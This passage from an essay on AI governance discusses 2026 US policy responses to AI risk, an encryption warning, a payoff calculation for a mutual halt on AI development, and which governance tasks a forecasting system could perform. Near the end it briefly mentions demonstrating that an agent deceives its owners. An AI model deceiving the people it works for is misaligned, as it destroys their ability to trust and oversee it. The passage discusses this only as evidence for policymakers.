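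The government did not go back to leaving companies alone. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June, executives who had supported deregulation were calling the government's improvised interventions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Senior officials then spent months discussing possible safeguards, often daily, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026). These discussions led to the White House Accord, under which companies police themselves.

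Public concern didn't produce binding rules either. *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI* (Hindustan Times) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans want the development of powerful AI slowed or halted, but the advisers with the most influence on Trump argued that regulation would hurt the economy and help China. Some also doubted the people giving the warnings. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, Sacks, a Trump adviser, suggested that it was "orchestrated". A forecaster with no stake in the industry would be harder to dismiss this way. This supports Critch's preference for neutral people, though he was referring to the audience rather than the source.

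Officials moved faster on encryption, acting before a disaster. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to stronger methods. *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the change the same day.

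The agencies didn't name the affected systems, presumably to avoid helping attackers, and the warning caused confusion. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. Any government that warns about a dangerous ability must choose how much to disclose, because the details that would let outsiders check the claim may also let them use the ability.

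In these cases, evidence was enough when officials could protect their own banks or networks without conceding anything to a rival, but not when the response would have restrained American companies. Better evidence of danger might not change that, because a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still fear that others will cheat.

A simple calculation separates the two beliefs. Say a joint halt is worth 10 to a government, halting while its rival secretly continues is worth −20, and continuing is worth 0. If the rival will comply with probability *q*, halting is better when

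10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) > 0,

which means that *q* must be above 67%. If new evidence convinces the government that continuing is worth −5, the threshold falls to 50%. The evidence makes an agreement easier to accept, but a government that gives its rival a 30% chance of complying will still refuse. Forecasts of whether the other side will comply, and whether inspectors would catch it if it didn't, may therefore be worth more than another demonstration of danger.

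A commenter on Critch's post argued that a shock can change politicians' priorities without making them any wiser, so it helps people who already have a plan and know the officials involved. A frightening demonstration is more likely to lead to a treaty if negotiators already have a draft.

### Which parts a question-answering system could do

| Task | Is knowledge missing? | Can people check the answer? | Who carries it out? | Does it work against holdouts? |
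|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the chance of a harm | Yes | Over many forecasts, but badly for unprecedented events | Officials who use the forecast | No |
| Demonstrating what a model can do | Often, outside the companies | Yes, by repeating the demonstration | Developers and independent testers | No |
| Forecasting the effect of a policy | Yes | In part, since only one future happens | Officials who choose the policy | No |
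| Signing and enforcing an agreement | Sometimes, about whether others will comply | There is usually no answer to check | Governments | Only through sanctions or force |

A question-answering system could do nearly all the forecasting, and forecasting firms have begun to find government customers. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that one such firm, Mantic, has worked for the British government. The system could do less of the work in demonstrations, because somebody has to run an agent to show that it deceives its owners. It could still find a software flaw for engineers to confirm.

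Unlike patches or inspections, evidence might persuade a holdout government to join an agreement, but only if that government has underestimated the danger or misjudged its rivals. A leader who understands the risk and is willing to take it would carry on despite the forecast.
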